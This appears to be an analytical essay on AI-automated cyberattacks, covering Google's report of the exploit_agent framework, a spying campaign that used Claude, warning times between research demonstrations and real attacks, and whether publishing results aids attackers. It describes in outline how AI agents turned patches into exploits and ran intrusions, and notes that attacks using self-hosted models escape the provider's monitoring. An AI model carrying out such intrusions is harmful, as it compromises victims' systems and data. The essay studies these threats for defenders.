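In November 2026 Google reported that attackers had automated the whole process with a program called exploit_agent. It compared popular web applications before and after each security patch, identified what the patch had fixed, then wrote and ran an exploit. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that Google found the program on a server its operator had left exposed, next to data stolen from victims. The operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

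Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee told Information Age (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, 2026) that this was the first case Google had identified in which attackers used language models to automate everything from finding the flaw to breaking in. The closest earlier demonstration is CVE-Genie, which automatically turned patches and public descriptions into exploits in September 2025, 14 months earlier. The first study of public flaws came 31 months before the case.

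| Case | Date used | Closest earlier demonstration | Apparent warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spying campaign with Claude | Detected September 2025 | Incalmo, January 2025 | About 8 months |
| Exploit for an unknown flaw | Announced May 2026 | Smart contracts, December 2025 | About 5 months |
| Automatic attacks from patches | Announced November 2026 | CVE-Genie, September 2025 | About 14 months |

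None of the three demonstrations came from a government institute, and only the smart-contract study involved a safety-motivated nonprofit. AISI first reported a model completing a whole simulated network in April 2026, about seven months after Anthropic had detected the spying campaign. The report came too late to warn that AI could help attackers move through networks, but it did give new information about how often a model could do this without any human approval.

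### Why the real warning was shorter

Investigators may take months to notice an attack, so the apparent warning time is the real warning time plus the delay in detection. Counting to the date of an announcement adds another delay. Anthropic announced the spying campaign on 13 November 2025, about two months after detecting it, so using that date would increase the apparent warning time from eight months to ten.

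In June 2025, Anthropic had already identified an attacker who used Claude inside victims' networks while people directed the operation. It reported this on 27 August. If this earlier case counts, the warning time after Incalmo was only about five months.

Investigators see only some of the attacks. Anthropic can monitor how people use Claude, but not how they use models that run on their own computers, and exploit_agent could use such models. In the May case, Google could tell that the criminals had used AI partly because the model had left chatty notes in the code, which a more careful attacker would have deleted. Google found exploit_agent on an exposed server. It had said in the September edition of its report that it hadn't observed fully autonomous attacks, but such attacks may already have been under way without its knowledge.

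Google's analysts don't think they caught the first cases. CyberScoop reports that criminals had probably used AI to build such an exploit before May 2026. Hultquist told Axios that for every unknown flaw Google can trace to AI, "there are probably many more" (*AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns*). By September he assumed that all the attackers Google follows used AI in some way (ITPro, *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*).

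If a spy agency secretly used one of these abilities before academics showed it in public, the real warning time for that ability would be negative. The figures of five, eight and 14 months are best treated as upper limits for the chosen pairs of events.

Even a long warning helps only if someone acts on it. Google's analysts had been expecting criminals to use AI-built exploits, especially after Big Sleep found its flaw in SQLite, so that demonstration influenced what they looked for. Anthropic, however, reports that the spying campaign "prompted a significant response". The company improved its tools for recognising hacking requests and began developing systems to detect autonomous attacks early. The Incalmo paper, which an Anthropic researcher helped to write, had shown eight months earlier that such attacks were coming. The attack seems to have sped up Anthropic's defensive work more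 than the paper did.

For individual flaws, there may be almost no warning. In late August 2026, attackers were exploiting two flaws in PaperCut's print-management software before the public knew about them. Within a day of their disclosure, security researchers had used language models to write working exploits. Four days after disclosure, investigators were tracking a campaign that probably used language models too, and it went on to hit hundreds of organisations. Riley reports that in one case the attackers controlled the victim's domain within minutes.

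### Whether publishing helped attackers

Attackers might also learn from a demonstration that can warn defenders. Some attackers certainly use published tools. Google's May 2026 report describes attackers, probably linked to China, who used Hexstrike and Strix against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian security company. Both tools let AI agents carry out parts of a penetration test. In the autumn, Google saw other attackers using CAIRN and a modified version of PentAGI, which do similar work.

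Attackers also reuse old knowledge. Some tried a Claude add-on containing lessons from more than 85,000 real flaws that the Chinese bug bounty site WooYun collected between 2010 and 2016. People had reported those flaws so that companies could fix them.

These cases show that releasing working tools and detailed data can help attackers, but they are much weaker evidence against publishing test results. The spying group that used Claude relied mostly on ordinary open-source hacking tools, which penetration testers had used for years, and wrote its own software to connect them. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the group got the idea from an academic paper or a government test.

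If other people would soon have shown the same thing, publishing gave attackers only a short head start. A critic can't easily argue both that AISI's results made no difference to defenders, because everyone would have learned the same things anyway, and that the results gave attackers dangerous new ideas.

Both could be true if defenders and attackers need different things from a publication. A company deciding whether to install patches faster needs evidence that AI can exploit the flaws they fix, and a trustworthy success rate is enough. An attacker who is already convinced needs a working tool, so publishing the harness would help the attacker far more than the company.

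This is a good reason to publish results without the most dangerous details, as AISI and Fang and colleagues did. However, outsiders then can't repeat the tests, so Rohlf's doubts about the April 2024 study remain partly unanswered. Google Project Zero wrote in 2024 that it wanted to keep the gap between public and private knowledge "as small as possible", but it too published Big Sleep's discovery without releasing the tool.

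Google says that the AI hacking tools already public are easier to detect, at least for now, because agents running without restrictions leave a noisy trail of activity.
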